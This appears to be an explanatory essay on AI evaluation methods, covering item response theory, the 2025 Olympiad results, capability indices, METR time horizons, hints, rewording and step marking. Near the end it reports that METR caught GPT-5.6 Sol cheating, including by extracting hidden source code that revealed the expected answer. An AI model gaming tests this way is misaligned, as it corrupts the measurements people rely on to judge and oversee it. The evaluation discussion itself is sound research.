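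Suppose a solver with an ability of 1 faces two questions, one of difficulty 0 and one of difficulty 2. Her chances are 0.73 and 0.27, so she can expect to get one right. A second solver has an even chance on each question and can also expect to get one right. In this version of the theory, the estimate of a solver's ability depends only on the total, so both get an ability of 1. But the formula never gives equal chances on questions of unequal difficulty, so it can't describe the second solver, and we can't tell this from her total.

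A check of fit, which compares a solver's answers with the formula's predictions, reveals the problem. Suppose each solver answers 100 questions of each difficulty. The formula predicts about 73 right answers on the easier questions and 27 on the harder ones, but the second solver gets about 50 right on each. Luck would typically change these counts by only four or five.

An examiner can also summarise the fit in one number. For each question, she counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtracts the predicted chance of a right answer, P, squares the result and divides it by P(1 − P). For a solver who fits the formula, the average over all the questions should be about 1. For the second solver, it is about 1.54, because she gets more easy questions wrong and more hard ones right than the formula predicts.

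The theory assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. This is doubtful when the solvers include both people and language models, since models often fail at things that students find easy. If an examiner estimates difficulty from people's answers, a model may look like the second solver. She can instead estimate it from models' answers, but "difficult" then means difficult for those models, and a new model trained differently may not fit that order either.

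### The gap in the 2025 Olympiad

Even for solvers who fit the theory, a test measures abilities poorly when they fall in a gap between the difficulties of its questions. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had such a gap. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the results of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's experimental models with difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The models solved the five problems rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, but not the sixth, which was rated 50.

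The models' level was therefore somewhere between 25 and 50, but earlier programs had already reached that range. A Google model had solved an American olympiad problem rated 30, and Google's specialised AlphaProof had solved a 2024 International Olympiad problem rated 40. Nobody could tell from the 2025 score whether the new models were better than these programs.

The formula shows that a test can miss a large difference in ability when there is a gap in the difficulty of its questions. Suppose a test has five questions of difficulty 0 and one of difficulty 10. A solver with an ability of 4 can expect to get 4.91 of the six right, and one with an ability of 6 can expect 5.01. These scores are almost the same, but on a question of difficulty 5 the solvers' chances would be 27% and 73%. Adding more questions of difficulty 0 would hardly help to distinguish them.

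Chen's ratings also describe how hard the problems are for people. In the problem he rated easiest, the main step is noticing that one of the lines must lie along a side of a triangle. None of the publicly available models tried by MathArena, a testing project, could solve this problem, and the experimental models took paragraphs of algebra to prove the step. The experimental models' result was better evidence of reliability, because they had only one submission and solved all five problems with complete proofs.

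### One index or eighteen scales

The research group Epoch AI also uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. But the order depended on the subject. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, a record at the time, but Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on software engineering, 167 to 164.

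An index of this kind is based on the assumption that one quantity explains most of the differences between models. Factor analysis partly supports this, but the index can't show what a model will fail at. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

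It is also unclear how much a model has improved when its score rises by five points. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units like those of a thermometer. A rise from 160 to 165 may be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 120 to 125. In the simple formula above, each point multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, but that doesn't make every point equally useful or hard to gain.

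*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives each model an ability profile. It introduces 18 scales, each for a different demand that a question can make on the solver. Each scale has a written rubric that people can use to rate any question, even one nobody has tried to answer. The ratings therefore don't change when better models appear. A program can use them, along with a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, to predict whether a model will succeed on new questions.

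Suppose a model can handle logical demands up to level 4 and spatial demands up to level 2. One problem has a logical demand of 4 and a spatial demand of 1, and another has a logical demand of 2 and a spatial demand of 3. Both add up to 5, so the two problems might get the same score on a single difficulty scale. But the model's profile predicts that the model will solve the first problem and fail the second.

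These scales assume that the demands people recognise in a question are also what make it hard for a model. The Alice in Wonderland problem is a counterexample. Its four versions would presumably get the same ratings, yet an early release of GPT-4 almost always solved one and almost never solved another. The scales are better at predicting that a model will struggle with a demanding problem than at finding unexpected failures on easy ones.

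### Difficulty as the time people take

The evaluation organisation METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It gave o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon refers to human working time, and that the model itself usually takes much less. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

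METR pays specialists to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a version of the formula from item response theory in which difficulty depends on the logarithm of people's time, so each doubling of the time divides the model's odds of success by the same number. Suppose that number is 1.82 and the model's horizon is two hours. Its predicted success rate is then about 65% on tasks that take people one hour, and 80% on tasks that take them about 24 minutes.

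A 50% success rate can mean that a model solves half the tasks every time, or that it solves every task half the time. GPT-5, with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, was in between. Among tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes people was therefore a poor guide to whether GPT-5 could do it within this range.

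Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks to test the assumption that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models. The assumption held fairly well overall, but between two and 30 minutes, difficulty for models hardly rose with human time. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold.

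The estimates become less certain as models improve, because few of the tasks are long enough to challenge them. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March, METR (2026) noted that the choice of tasks still often made the estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

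The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's results are therefore better evidence of how fast horizons have grown than of how long any one horizon is.

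In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results, which included much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

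The new tests also included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon measured on software tasks would not have shown these weaknesses.

Horizons also seem to be much shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons that others had extrapolated from scores on the Epoch index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure those horizons itself. But METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks,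 and its own tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

### Graded hints

An examiner can measure how close an unsuccessful solver is to the answer by giving a series of prepared hints, from vague to nearly complete, and recording the first one that lets the solver reach it. If the problem is to double the area of a square, the first hint might be to cut the square into pieces, the second to cut it along a diagonal, and the third to build a new square on the diagonal.

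This assumes that the hints suit the solver's method. The hint about diagonals would not help a model that had started with algebra and made a mistake there. An examiner who used only these hints might conclude that the model was far from a solution when it needed only a small correction.

In one respect, hints are a better test for models than for people. A pupil still remembers the first hint when she tries the second, but a tester can give the same model each hint in a new conversation and repeat this many times to calculate a success rate for each hint. The tester should also include an irrelevant hint of similar length to check whether extra text alone changes the result.

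Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave models hints about patterns and let them keep notes. This helped little with visual pattern puzzles or with searching boxes for hidden tokens, but it helped more consistently in a card-sorting test, where the model has to work out the sorting rule and notice when it changes. Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that some of the models' weaknesses are therefore fundamental. But a hint can also fail because it addresses the wrong difficulty, so it would be better to try several kinds before drawing that conclusion.

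Another way to find out what a solver lacks is to increase the load without changing the method. In the box search, a solver can always avoid mistakes by ruling out boxes one at a time. When the text version went from eight boxes and one token at a time to 12 boxes and two tokens, o4-mini's score fell from 0.95 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while GPT-5 stayed at 1. This suggests that o4-mini had trouble keeping track of the boxes, not that it lacked the method.

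### Changing the wording

Testers measure robustness by writing several versions of each problem that differ only on the surface. Wang and colleagues did this with about 300 questions from GeomRel by renaming the points, adding irrelevant facts or doing both. GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores went up in some groups of questions and down in others. Renaming the points raised the score in more than half of the comparisons, so a tester who looked only for drops would have missed much of the instability.

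An average score can completely hide how much a solver's success varies between versions of the same problem. Suppose two solvers each answer five versions of 100 problems and get 80% right. The first solves the same 80 problems in every version, while the second fails one version of each problem. The share of problems solved in all five versions is 80% for the first solver and zero for the second. This stricter measure gives no more credit for solving four versions of a problem than for solving none, so it is best to report both measures.

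Feng and colleagues rotated GeoBench's diagrams by up to 20° and found that the average scores of four models changed little, but they did not report how many individual answers changed. A test like this also detects only the weaknesses its designers think of. A model that does well on rotated diagrams may still fail when the points have different names.

### Marking the steps

A solver can reach the right answer through faulty steps, and marking the steps can reveal this. Wang and colleagues checked GPT-3.5-Turbo's work on 50 problems from an existing geometry benchmark. The model got 18 answers right but correctly identified the relationships in the figure in only six cases, so at least 12 of the right answers came with a mistake about the figure.

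Marking the steps can also show what a solver understood when the answer is wrong. In one GeomRel question, triangle ABC has a right angle at B, and the task is to identify how AB and BC are related. GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly defined the hypotenuse as the side opposite the right angle, but then called BC the hypotenuse and concluded that AB and BC were not perpendicular. A teacher would give some credit for the definition and know what to explain next.

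Partial credit can also make up for some of a test's gaps in difficulty. In MathArena's marking of the 2025 Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one problem and got substantial partial credit on two others, which distinguishes it from a model that solved one problem and made no progress on the rest. On the sixth problem, MathArena offered a point just for a construction that reached the right final answer, but no model earned it.

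Automatic scoring of software has the same weakness as marking only answers. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts. Counting them as successes includes skill at exploiting the test in the measure, while counting them as failures may leave out tasks that the model could have done honestly.

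The main weakness of marking steps is that a model's written steps may not be the ones that produced its answer. This matters more for an explanation of a diagnosis or forecast than for a proof, whose steps are valid or invalid however the model found them. A marker can judge whether the explanation supports the conclusion, but not whether the model relied on it.
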